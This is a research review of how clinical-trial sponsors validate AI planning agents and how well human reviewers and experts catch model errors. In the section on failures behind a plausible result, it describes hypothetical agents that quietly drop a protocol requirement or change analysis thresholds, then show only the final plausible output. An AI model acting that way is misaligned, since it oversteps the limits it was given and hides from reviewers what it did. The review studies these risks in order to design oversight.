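Reversibility is also debatable, because staff can easily reject a hospital on the list but are unlikely to restore one that the model dropped before they saw it. The table shows how the score changes under other assumptions.

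| Assumption | Calculation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL's own ratings | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 = 6.9 | Moderate |
| Indirect patient impact | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 8.6 | Moderate |
| Indirect patient impact, and only partly reversible | 5.5 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 10.7 | High |
| Patient impact similar to a change in eligibility | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1.5 = 10.3 | High |

A patient impact of 1.5 would move the tool to "high" regardless of its calculated score, because that value sets a minimum category. A value of 1.25 fits VITAL's definitions better, since 1.5 is for implications for eligibility and a site ranking does not change the criteria. The argument for 1.5 is that an eligible patient with no site nearby is excluded in practice. If the tool drops hospitals before anyone has looked at them, "partly reversible" also fits better than "easy to reverse", and combining that rating with 1.25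 makes the tool high-risk. If staff review all 200 hospitals, "moderate" is reasonable.

Burugupalli and colleagues say their numbers are illustrative and do not come from data. They tested how much the results depend on the size of the multipliers by raising them from 1.25 and 1.5 to 1.35 and 1.55 in one version, and lowering them to 1.1 and 1.25 in another.

| Use | Original | Larger multipliers | Smaller multipliers |
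|---|---|---|---|
| Site selection | 6.9, moderate | 7.4, moderate | 6.1, moderate |
| Epidemiology analysis | 10.0, high | 10.8, high | 8.8, moderate |
| Enrolment rescue | 11.7, high | 14.8, high | 8.0, moderate |
| Trial design | 30.4, very high | 33.5, very high | 17.6, high |

Site selection always scored lowest and trial design highest, but the smaller multipliers moved three of the four uses down a category. Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that each organisation should set its own multipliers and thresholds. This is sensible, but a company that wants less work could choose values that produce a lower category. A company can limit this risk by having its quality function fix the values before anyone proposes a tool.

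The test could not show whether the moderate rating for site selection is right, because it changed the size of the multipliers but not the level assigned to each use. "No plausible impact" stayed at 1.0 in every version. Burugupalli and colleagues add that the factors may interact in ways that multiplication does not capture. For example, poor transparency may matter more when an action is hard to reverse.

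### Failures behind a plausible result

An agent can make a serious mistake and still produce a sensible-looking recommendation. Burugupalli and colleagues give an example for each of three planning tasks:

- **Site selection:** one component reads the protocol correctly and another finds the right enrolment records. But the information passed between them leaves out the sites' current capacity, so the ranking is misleading.
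- **Enrolment rescue:** the agent correctly notices that enrolment is behind plan but blames the sites, when the real cause is the eligibility criteria.
- **Trial design:** the power calculation is valid, but the agent gives the wrong weight to recruitment or patient burden and recommends an unsuitable design.

Testing each component separately may miss such failures, as in the site-selection example, where both components pass their own tests. ACRO asked FDA to let sponsors decide whether to assess the risk of linked models separately, together or both, as long as they explain their choice. But Burugupalli and colleagues conclude that a company cannot infer how a system performs from how its parts perform. Their position is stronger for site selection, because the error occurs between the parts. Small error rates also add up. An agent that gets each of five steps right 95% of the time gets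 all five right only 77% of the time.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics* (Ang, Lipovich and colleagues, 2026) reviews agents that analyse biological data. When a step fails, such an agent may change a setting and try again. Fixing a file path is harmless, but changing a quality threshold or a statistical comparison can change the conclusion. If the system keeps only the final successful run, nobody can see the alternatives it tried.

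A planning agent could do the same. Suppose the heart trial's protocol requires an echocardiography laboratory, and the agent finds only 25 suitable hospitals. It drops the requirement and returns a full list of 60. The hospitals are all reputable, so the lead has no reason to suspect that 35 of them cannot do the main heart scan. Ang and colleagues propose that researchers define which decisions an agent may make alone and place checks where a change would affect the conclusion. Under such a rule, the agent could correct a misspelt hospital name but would have to stop before changing a selection criterion.

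Burugupalli and colleagues set a condition for effective oversight that applies to all these cases. The reviewer needs enough information, authority and time to prevent or contain the harm. In the echocardiography example, the lead would need:

- **information:** a notice that the agent dropped a requirement, and a list of the hospitals this affects
- **authority:** the power to restore the requirement and rerun the ranking without permission from the vendor
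- **time:** a chance to do this before the questionnaires go out, and enough hours for the job.

Before using the tool, a company can check whether the lead has enough time for a full review. If reviewing 200 hospitals takes ten hours and the lead has only four, the lead can review only 80. The company must then allow more time, openly narrow the task or stop describing the review as complete.

Meeting the condition gives the reviewer a fair chance of catching an error but does not show that the reviewer will. VITAL provides no evidence on that point. Its four cases show how to classify a tool and choose tests for it. Two, site selection and epidemiology analysis, describe real AstraZeneca systems in general terms, and the other two are illustrations. Burugupalli and colleagues list the kinds of failure they identified but do not report how many errors occurred or how many a reviewer caught.

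They plan to study three to five agents over 12 to 18 months in at least two organisations, AstraZeneca and IQVIA. The study may measure whether independent assessors choose the same risk category, how long validation decisions take and what share of known failures the validation tests detect. These results would be useful, but the last measure concerns tests of the system, not a feasibility lead's everyday checks. Both companies helped to design VITAL, so an outside evaluation would carry more weight.

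### Who should own the decision?

Oversight of a site ranking can be divided among a reviewer, a business owner and a quality function. The reviewer, here the feasibility lead, accepts or changes each recommendation. The business owner, such as the head of clinical operations, decides whether to use the tool and how to weigh enrolment against other goals. The quality function checks that the tests and the review follow the agreed procedure.

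VITAL divides responsibility in a similar way. The sponsor remains accountable for the tool's intended use, the suitability of the data, user training and the acceptance of risk. Quality and governance staff approve the validation strategy, the risk that remains after controls, and the rules for retesting. The team that builds the workflow is responsible for connecting the tools and recording what the agent does, so it largely determines what the reviewer can see. The interviewees agreed that technical teams should not be solely accountable.

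Both the business owner and the quality function have a say on the remaining risk. If the head of clinical operations wants to use a ranking and the quality function objects, the company needs to have decided in advance who prevails. VITAL's template for validation decisions records the approving function and any substantial dissent, so the disagreement is at least visible later.

CROs put more responsibility on the person using the tool. In its principles for responsible AI, ACRO (2023) says that keeping a human in the loop creates an expectation that the operator is accountable for decisions. It also recommends making a senior leader accountable for overseeing a company's AI work. In its 2026 comments, ACRO leaves decisions about the experimental drug with the sponsor. It calls the sponsor the "Clinical Fiduciary", the party that must interpret safety signals and provide medical oversight.

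These positions are compatible when the sponsor's own staff decide whether to continue a trial. They are less compatible for site selection, where the operator often works for the CRO. If the CRO's lead approves a poor list, the lead is accountable as the operator, while the sponsor remains accountable under ICH E6(R3). Blaming the lead is reasonable only for errors they had the information, authority and time to catch. Whoever decided to show the lead only 60 names is responsible for a hospital that the model left off that list.

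EFPIA, the European sponsors' trade body, emphasises organisation more than the individual reviewer. Its *AI Across the Medicines Lifecycle* (2025) describes a governance model that specifies "who does what, when, and with what evidence" from planning to monitoring. The practices it describes include multidisciplinary panels and validation by independent teams, but a human in the loop only "where required". None of its four case studies is about choosing sites. In a separate position paper, EFPIA limits its recommendations to uses that may affect safety, the balance of benefits and risks, or related regulatory decisions. Many site rankings and enrolment forecasts would fall outside that scope, so their owners would decide how much review they need.

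*Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* (Lee, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework for trials in Taiwan that, unlike VITAL, would leave consequential decisions with the investigator, the doctor responsible for the trial at a site. Nobody has tested the framework in a trial. It differs from VITAL partly because its tasks include screening patients and monitoring whether staff follow the protocol. Investigators are well placed to judge those outputs because they know the patients. They would be a poor choice to decide on a site ranking, because their own hospital may be on the list.

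The software vendor's role is the least settled. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA’s AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that several organisations commenting on FDA's draft asked the agency to address how responsibility divides between vendors and sponsors. EMA names the trial sponsor among the responsible parties, according to GaBI Online's *European position paper on AI in medicinal product lifecycle*. The Critical Path Institute (C-Path), a non-profit that works on drug development, similarly seeks to take responsibility for outcomes in its own work that outside AI tools influence, according to its *Statement of AI Ethical Use and Principles*.

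Making the user responsible for the decision gives the sponsor a reason to check the tool, but the vendor may be the only one who knows that an update has changed how the tool handles missing data. The sponsor therefore still needs the contract terms on updates described in the previous section.

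## How good is the expert judgement that checks the model?

In most studies, experts forecast trial results no better than someone who answers 50% every time, and investigators are far too optimistic about enrolment and deadlines. When company forecasters adjust a model's figures, downward changes usually make the forecast more accurate and upward changes often make it less accurate. Nearly all of this evidence comes from experts working without a model or from sales forecasting, so it applies only indirectly to experts reviewing planning models.

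Reviewers can catch some errors without any forecasting skill. A feasibility lead can notice that a ranking of hospitals used last month's protocol without being able to predict how many patients each hospital will enrol. But a committee that raises a model's probability of success from 7% to 10% is making its own forecast. The change helps only if the committee knows something that the model didn't take into account.

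### Forecasts of trial results

Jonathan Kimmelman's group at McGill University has asked several sets of specialists to forecast the results of trials that had not yet reported. The group scores the forecasts with the Brier score, where lower is better. An expert who gives a trial a 90% chance of success scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. Answering 50% always scores 0.25. The table also shows the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

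| Forecasters | Question | Experts' Brier score | Always 50% | Past success rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 137 oncologists | Will the trial meet its main goal? | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| 148 cancer specialists | Will the trial meet its main goal? | 0.21–0.22 | 0.25 | – | 0.70–0.73 |
| Investigators, on their own trials | Will it meet its main goal? | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Investigators, on their own trials | Will it recruit everyone planned? | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
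| Investigators, on their own trials | Will it close on time? | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

The first row comes from *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* by Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues. Each oncologist forecast the outcomes of five trials in their own specialty. They expected 34% of the trials to succeed and 40% did, so they weren't too optimistic overall, but they could not tell which trials would succeed. Averaging their forecasts improved the Brier score to 0.25, which is no better than answering 50% for every trial. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post, in *Ethical Considerations Before Launching a Clinical Cancer Trial*, that better incentives for accuracy might have changed the result.

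Experts did better in a later study, *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023). It collected 1,217 forecasts from specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma, who clearly beat the 50% benchmark. Their AUC was close to the 0.74 that Doane reported for his model, although the trials were different. The forecasts covered only 25 trials, so a few surprising results could have changed the scores noticeably.

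Doussau's team also had a random half of the specialists practise by forecasting five completed trials, then told them how accurate they had been. The practice made no detectable difference to their later forecasts, so a sponsor should not expect a short course to make reviewers better forecasters.

Neurologists did worse. Atanasov, Diamantaras and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of the expert crowd prediction of response*, asked 71 experts about three trials, one each in stroke, multiple sclerosis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. The experts' average forecast was much less accurate than a deliberately noncommittal one for the stroke trial, and about as accurate for the other two. The experts also gave ranges that they were 95% sure would contain the result, but only 44% of them gave ranges that did. The Pfizer enrolment model's ranges were also too narrow, but by much less.

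*Predicting clinical trial results* (Kimmelman, Mandel and Benjamin, 2023) reviews five of the group's studies and concludes that individual experts' forecasts are often uninformative, but that pooled forecasts often give some indication of which trials will succeed. One reviewer's doubt about a model's estimate of a trial's chance of success is therefore weak evidence that the estimate is wrong, and doubt shared by several experts is somewhat stronger evidence.

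### Forecasts of enrolment and deadlines

The last three rows of the table come from Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*. They emailed the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials, and 740 replied. On average, investigators gave their trial a 79% chance of reaching its recruitment target, but only 43% of trials did. They gave it a 72% chance of closing on time, but only 13% of trials did.

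The study may overstate the problem. A trial that recruited 99 of 100 planned participants counted as a failure, and the 13% comes from a sample with unusually many late trials. Among about 7,300 similar trials on the registry, 27% closed on time, which is still far below 72%. Investigators answered an unpaid five-minute survey, and some may have wanted to sound confident about their own work. Most of the trials were academic, so a company's feasibility staff might do better.

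There is less evidence on sponsors. In the Pfizer study, trial managers' targets were less accurate than the model's predictions, but the targets were partly aspirations. Fezzi compared the first registered target with actual enrolment in 674 Phase 3 cancer trials. The median completed trial enrolled 2% more people than planned, while the median stopped trial enrolled 47% of its target. The completed trials may have reached their targets by staying open longer or adding sites, so these figures do not show that sponsors forecast the speed of enrolment well.

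*Using evidence when planning for trial recruitment* lists several explanations for over-optimistic forecasts. People base their estimates on past successes, overlook differences between trials and think they are better than average. A reviewer who checks an enrolment model by remembering a trial that went well is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Protocol amendments

An amendment is a change to a trial after regulators have approved it. Amendments give a rough idea of what expert review of protocols misses, because experts reviewed each protocol before it was amended. In 2021/22 the UK's ethics committees handled 7,175 substantial amendments, compared with 2,674 new studies, according to *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials*.

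*Improving Protocol Design Feasibility to Drive Drug Development Economics and Performance* (Getz, 2014) reviews early work by the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development on the cost of protocol amendments and on unnecessary procedures. Tufts grades amendments on four levels, from completely avoidable to completely unavoidable. Its 2016 study placed about 45% of substantial amendments in the two avoidable levels. Estimates from that year put the average cost of an amendment in the US at between $141,000 and $535,000.

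The avoidable share doesn't measure what proportion of flaws experts miss, because nobody counted the flaws that reviewers corrected before approval. It may also be too high, since a mistake looks more avoidable once someone has found it. Still, the Tufts figure suggests that expert review lets through many problems that a company could have fixed at the planning stage.

### What happens when experts adjust a forecast

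The most detailed evidence comes from companies that forecast product sales. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 forecasts from a drug company, a food company, a household products maker and a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast and staff then decided whether to change it. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of staff time.

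*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that adjustments at the three manufacturers reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. This modest gain combines two opposite effects, which an earlier version of the study shows separately (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*).

| Adjustment by the three manufacturers | Number | Model's average error | Error after adjustment | Wrong direction |
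|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
| Downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |

A minority of very bad upward adjustments caused most of the added error. The median error after an upward change fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%. Small changes achieved little, and the smaller half of upward adjustments went in the right direction only 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people make large changes only when they have a good reason, but often make small ones just to show that they are doing their job.

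The retailer's results looked much worse, because upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But its staff were often estimating how much stock to hold, which they deliberately set higher than expected sales. The same confusion can arise in trial planning. If a feasibility lead changes a hospital's forecast from 12 patients to 20, the sponsor needs to know whether 20 is a prediction or a target.

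Later work mostly confirms these findings. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, re-analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products, and upward adjustments were again more likely to make them worse. They found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked. Forecasters seemed instead to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

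Results from the drug company Organon were worse still. Its headquarters sent model forecasts of drug sales to experts in 37 countries, who could change them freely. In Franses and Legerstee (2010), *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts*, the experts' forecasts were on average less accurate than the model's at every horizon from one to twelve months. By one measure, the experts did worst at around six months, the horizon that mattered most to the company and affected their bonuses.

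Two differences limit how far these results apply to trials. First, sales staff see the outcome within weeks, while a feasibility lead may wait a year or more and so has less chance to learn from mistakes. Second, the software in the four-company study was often poor. At some of the companies, repeating the latest sales figure was more accurate than the software's forecast. When a model is better, experts can improve its forecasts less and can make them worse by more.

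### Structured elicitation

A project team that helps to estimate its own drug's probability of success has a vested interest in the answer, as Doane points out. Structured elicitation is a formal way of collecting expert opinion that tries to limit such biases. GSK and Novartis have both used a version called the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, which works roughly as follows:

1. A facilitator gives all the experts the same summary of the evidence and defines exactly what they are estimating, such as the drug's true effect on blood pressure.
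2. Each expert privately writes down a range of plausible values and how likely the different parts of it are.
3. The facilitator shows everyone's answers, and the experts explain their differences.
4. The group agrees on a single probability distribution, which states how likely each size of effect is. It should reflect what an impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion.
5. A statistician combines this distribution with the trial's design to calculate the probability of success.

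Suppose a trial has a 90% chance of a positive result if the drug works as well as the team hopes. With half that effect the chance falls to about 37%, and with no effect it is 2.5%. The experts agree that these three cases have probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. The trial's probability of success is then:

0.25 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.025 = 0.42

A committee that relied on the 90% figure would assume that the drug works as well as the team hopes. The calculation replaces that assumption with the experts' uncertainty, although it is only as accurate as the probabilities they supply.

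Nobody appears to have published a test of whether structured elicitation leads sponsors to better decisions. Having experts answer privately first should stop a senior colleague from swaying the rest, and it leaves a record of who thought what. Kimmelman's studies offer only indirect support, because averaging forecasts helped the oncologists a little but did not correct the neurologists' stroke forecast. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024), which covers forecasting in general, recommends small groups chosen for their skill. A drug company would struggle to choose such a group because each expert sees few trial results.

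Inviting outsiders may also help less than expected. In the neurology study, independent experts were about as accurate as people involved in the trials.

### Combining an expert's estimate with a model's

A sponsor can combine the expert's forecast with the model's instead of choosing one. Suppose the model predicts that a trial will enrol 300 patients in its first year and the feasibility lead predicts 420. The table shows how two ways of combining these forecasts would perform if the trial enrolled 340 or 280 patients.

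| Method | Forecast | Error if 340 enrol | Error if 280 enrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 300 | 40 | 20 |
| Lead alone | 420 | 80 | 140 |
| Equal weights | 360 | 20 | 80 |
| 75% model, 25% lead | 330 | 10 | 50 |

Combining the model's forecast with the expert's can beat both if the true figure lies between them, but any combination is worse than the model alone if both are too high. Franses and Legerstee (2009) report in *Combining SKU-level sales forecasts from models and experts* that a weighted combination was usually the most accurate option in the Organon data. More experienced experts who departed only modestly from the model received more weight.

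Giving the model's forecast and the expert's adjusted forecast equal weight can be less accurate than using the model alone. On later data from the three manufacturers, Fildes and colleagues found that averaging the two reduced the error of upward-adjusted forecasts from 42.5% to 38.1%, but the model alone had an error of 32.3%. Averaging also worked poorly for downward adjustments, because it halves them and they were often too small already. A sponsor with enough past forecasts could therefore set separate weights for upward and downward adjustments.

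The sponsor should fix the weights before anyone sees the estimates, because the weights can decide the outcome. The drug in the earlier expected-value example breaks even at a 7.5% probability of success. Suppose the model's estimate is 7% and the experts' is 15%. Giving the experts only 10% of the weight produces a combined estimate of 7.8%, which is enough to fund the drug.

### Do experts override because of knowledge or optimism?

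Defenders of expert review say that experts know things that are missing from the data. A model trained on past enrolment may rank a hospital highly even though its investigator is leaving, something a feasibility lead could learn from one phone call. Experts can also consider a drug's earlier safety and efficacy results, which Doane's model could not use. The large improvement from downward adjustments to sales forecasts fits this view, since staff often seem to have had good reasons for them.

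Sceptics reply that experts override the model mostly because of optimism or politics. Fildes and colleagues cite a survey at one multinational in which 92% of forecasters thought organisational politics influenced their forecasts. In trial planning, a contract research organisation bidding for work and a project team defending its own drug have similar reasons to raise a forecast.

The evidence supports the sceptics on small and upward changes to forecasts, but it does not justify banning overrides. If a lead cuts a forecast because the investigator is leaving, a colleague can check that specific reason. But a lead who raises one because "this site always delivers" is probably relying on the kind of memory that makes investigators too optimistic.

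A sponsor's own records could help to separate the two explanations.

| What to examine | Suggests knowledge | Suggests optimism or politics |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A specific fact that a colleague can check | General confidence or a good relationship |
| Direction | Both upward and downward | Nearly always upward, or towards favoured sites |
| Timing | Soon after news about the site | Just before a bid or budget meeting |
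| Outcome | Closer to actual enrolment than the model's forecast | Further from it |

The direction of an override is weak evidence of whether it was right, because upward changes are correct if the model's forecasts are too low. The most useful comparison is between overrides that had a checkable reason and those that did not. If only the overrides with a checkable reason are more accurate than the model's forecasts, the sponsor knows which ones to keep.

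The comparison is possible only if staff write down their reasons before the outcome is known. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies said they recorded the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively. When asked, forecasters at those companies could not explain the changes they had made.

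## Do reviewers catch model errors before decisions are made?

We found no published study that measured how often reviewers catch a planning model's mistakes before a sponsor acts on them. In related tasks, people who check a model's output correct some errors, accept many others and reject much sound advice. They do best when they can compare the output with a document, such as a patient's medical record. Reviewers can check for some planning errors this way, but not for a wrong enrolment forecast.

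### Direct evidence from trial planning

We found no study that measured how often reviewers catch model errors in site selection, enrolment forecasting or protocol design. To measure this, researchers need outputs they know are wrong, reviewers who don't know which ones are wrong, and a count of the corrections.

Developers of planning tools recommend expert review. *A Machine Learning Approach for Recruitment Prediction in Clinical Trial Design* (2021) presents a model that forecasts monthly enrolment at each site, and its developers suggest that experts refine the forecasts. *ClinicalReTrial* (2026) describes AI agents that redesign protocols, and requires qualified medical professionals to review every change the agents suggest. Its case studies compare the agents' changes with redesigns that sponsors had already made.

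*TrialDesignBench* (2026) gives a strong reason for such review. It compares language models' designs for Phase 1 dose-finding trials with reference designs based on one expert workflow. No model matched the reference designs, and the models could be confidently wrong. Some mismatches may be reasonable alternatives, because the reference is not the only acceptable design. A benchmark like this can show that the designs need checking, but not whether a statistician would notice a confident mistake.

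Reviewers may know which parts of a trial design to check first. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an evaluation of trial designs written by language models, in which agreement was much lower for eligibility criteria and outcome measures than for recruitment and treatment plans.

The wider research on trial risk has the same gap. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence applications in clinical trial risk assessment* (Teodoro, Naderi and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 studies published between 2013 and July 2024. Only 45 concerned operational risk, and most of those predicted whether a trial would complete its phase or a drug would win approval. Nine covered other matters, such as enrolment, duration and site selection. Most of the 142 studies used only past data. The ten measures they reported most often all score the model's predictions, so they don't measure what a reviewer would do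 with a wrong one.

Some of those measures can also make a model look better than it is. Accuracy was the second most common, but a model that never flagged a trial would be 95% accurate on the Geneva dosing-error data. Teodoro and colleagues also cite a study in which models that predicted patients' outcomes did about as well as chance on trials outside their training data. Reviewers may therefore face many more wrong outputs than the developers' tests suggest.

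Research on recruitment tools includes little more about reviewers. *Natural Language Processing in Clinical Research Recruitment* (Bernasconi, Avakyan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 articles. Of these, 35 reported accuracy, 11 reported the effect on staff workload, and one measured how much human intervention the system needed. Twenty did not discuss human oversight or the level of automation.

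### Screening patients for trials

The closest well-studied task is eligibility screening, in which staff compare a patient's record with the trial's criteria. Wójcik and colleagues found that evidence on AI in trial operations was strongest for this task, although most of it came from past records or simulated screening. Two randomised studies tested people and AI together.

The larger study took place within an ongoing heart failure trial and was published in JAMA. According to Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds*, researchers randomly assigned 4,476 patients to screening by staff or by a language-model tool called RECTIFIER. Staff then briefly reviewed the charts of patients the tool had judged eligible. Screening with the tool and this review found 458 eligible patients, of whom 35 enrolled, while screening by staff alone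 found 284, of whom 19 enrolled. Three of the researchers hold equity in the company AIwithCare.

The trial's main measure was speed. HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* reports that eligible patients were identified sooner with the tool, with a hazard ratio of 1.78. Neither this figure nor the enrolment count shows how many of the tool's mistakes the staff corrected.

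The staff could correct only the mistake of passing an ineligible patient. In an earlier test on past records, which Aggarwal and Bhatt describe, RECTIFIER identified 92.3% of eligible patients and correctly excluded 93.9% of the others. At those rates, if 200 of 1,000 patients were eligible, the tool would pass about 185 of them, along with 49 ineligible patients. Staff who checked those 234 charts could remove the 49, but they would never see the 15 eligible patients the tool rejected. Manual screening in the same test would have missed slightly more, about 20, so the tool was still an improvement. But a sponsor cannot rely on staff review to catch eligible patients the tool rejects. Similarly, a feasibility lead who sees 60 hospitals cannot restore any of the other 140.

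In the second study, Ravi Parikh and his team had research staff prescreen cancer patients' records with or without AI and compared their accuracy. Staff with AI were 76% accurate and staff alone 71%, Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility*. AI alone did worse than staff alone, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*. Mendel.ai funded the study but had no role in its design or analysis.

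The effect of AI on accuracy varied widely between criteria. AI raised accuracy on biomarkers, which are measurable features of a tumour, from 81% to 91%. It lowered accuracy on performance status, a rating of how well a patient manages daily activities. Parikh reports that staff with AI did worse than staff without it in areas where the AI was badly wrong, which he attributes to automation bias. In other areas, staff doubted the AI when it was right, and staff with AI did worse than AI alone.

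Even a clear gain in accuracy is not enough to calculate the detection rate, because reviewers can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose the AI was right on 70% of items, slightly below the staff's 71%. The table shows which detection rates would produce the 76% accuracy that staff and AI achieved together.

| Correct AI outputs that staff wrongly changed | AI errors that staff must have corrected |
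|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 15% | 55% |

A sponsor that knows only the 76% figure cannot tell whether its staff accept nearly every output or catch half the errors but wrongly change many correct outputs. Staff who accept nearly everything need more reason to question the model, while staff who wrongly change correct outputs need better grounds for deciding which ones to question.

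Reviewers in another study did reject some of the AI's proposals. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes an evaluation by Loaiza-Bonilla and colleagues in which AI agents proposed 23,912 matches between patients and trials, and oncologists confirmed 17,912 (75%). These counts alone don't show how many of the roughly 6,000 rejected matches were wrong, or how many wrong matches the oncologists confirmed.

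It is unclear whether careful checking saves time. In Parikh's study, staff took about 37 minutes per chart with or without AI. He suggests that staff using AI spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people using AI matched the accuracy of manual review in much less time.

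### Checking protocols and trial outcomes

An agent that selects sites begins by extracting requirements from the protocol. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026) tested a tool for this task on 23 public protocols. It was 87.8% accurate, compared with 62.6% for general language models, so it got about one item in eight wrong. In a simulated workflow, 13 trial coordinators finished at least 40% faster with the tool and were more accurate.

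This is encouraging for the first step of site selection, but all three researchers work for the company that built the tool, and the group of coordinators was small. The gains in speed and accuracy also do not show how many of the tool's errors the coordinators corrected. Those errors are hard to define, because experts disagree about what a complete extraction should contain and miss items in long protocols. The team therefore used a language model to help settle the reference answers.

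A study of trial outcomes gives a better idea of how many errors reviewers can catch by checking only some cases. In large heart trials, a committee usually decides whether each reported event counts as an outcome such as a hospital stay for heart failure. Aggarwal and Bhatt describe a test by Martí-Castellote and colleagues of an AI on 1,597 possible events from a trial called DELIVER. The AI agreed with the committee on 83% of them. Accuracy rose to 91% when human reviewers checked the 16% of events about which the AI was least certain.

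If the committee's decisions are treated as correct, the AI made about 271 errors. Human review of about 256 events removed about 128 of these errors (47%), whereas reviewing the same number of events at random would have removed only about 43. Uncertainty was a useful guide to the errors, but more than half of them remained in events that nobody reviewed. Even so, the trial's main result, the estimated effect of the drug, was almost the same as with full committee review. Errors matter more in a site ranking, because each good hospital that the model wrongly drops is a separate loss.

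*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* applies the same idea to patient screening. When information is missing or unclear, the system emails the investigator, interprets the reply and classifies the patient again. Its developers tested it on synthetic cases. They also cite a study in which human feedback raised accuracy from 88.0% to 92.7%, cutting errors by about 39%.

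We have no comparable count for drug-safety reporting, where staff check case reports that software has sorted or coded.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Streamlining Software Reviews* (2024) quotes Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, who explains that automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation, and an omission error when they fail to act because the system did not alert them. For example, a feasibility lead makes a commission error by opening a trial site at an unsuitable hospital because the model ranked it highly, and an omission error by never asking about a suitable one because it is not on the list.

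Most experiments test commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 mammograms in the main set. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly, and the most experienced about 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to about 20% and 46%.

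The comparison exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct suggestions also raised the scores on the other mammograms. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) avoided this problem by including cases without AI. On their own, the 457 hospital clinicians in the study were 73% accurate at diagnosing the causes of breathing failure. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points, to about 62%, while a sound one raised it by only about 3, to about 76%.

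More recent language models create the same risk. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that received unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the group given errors scored about 62% on the other three.

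These doctors were free to override the AI's advice, as the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Their 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output, covered at least some of what the Act expects of reviewers, but many errors still got through.

People can also pick up a model's pattern without following any single recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants saw a risk score before making their own decisions. They anchored on the score, keeping their judgements close to it, and were no more accurate than without it. In some conditions the score also increased racial disparities in their decisions. An enrolment forecast could similarly anchor a planner who adjusts it. If the model predicts 20 patients and the planner would otherwise have guessed eight, the planner may settle on 16 and consider that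 a large correction.

### Ignoring good advice

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Kenya that shows the opposite problem. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The model read their notes during consultations and raised a red alert for anything it rated as seriously wrong. The officers could accept, change or ignore its advice.

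Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (odds ratio 0.77), but plausible values ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. An expert review of 2,000 consultations found that the AI improved the officers' notes and treatment plans.

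A panel also examined 1,000 of the red alerts. It rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, neutral in 40 and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered only 284 of their decisions justified.

At most 82 of the 716 unjustified decisions can have concerned advice that the panel rated neutral or worse, so most must have involved sound advice. Many of the unjustified decisions involved partial compliance, since the officers rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases. These totals do not show how many of the 42 unsafe outputs the officers followed.

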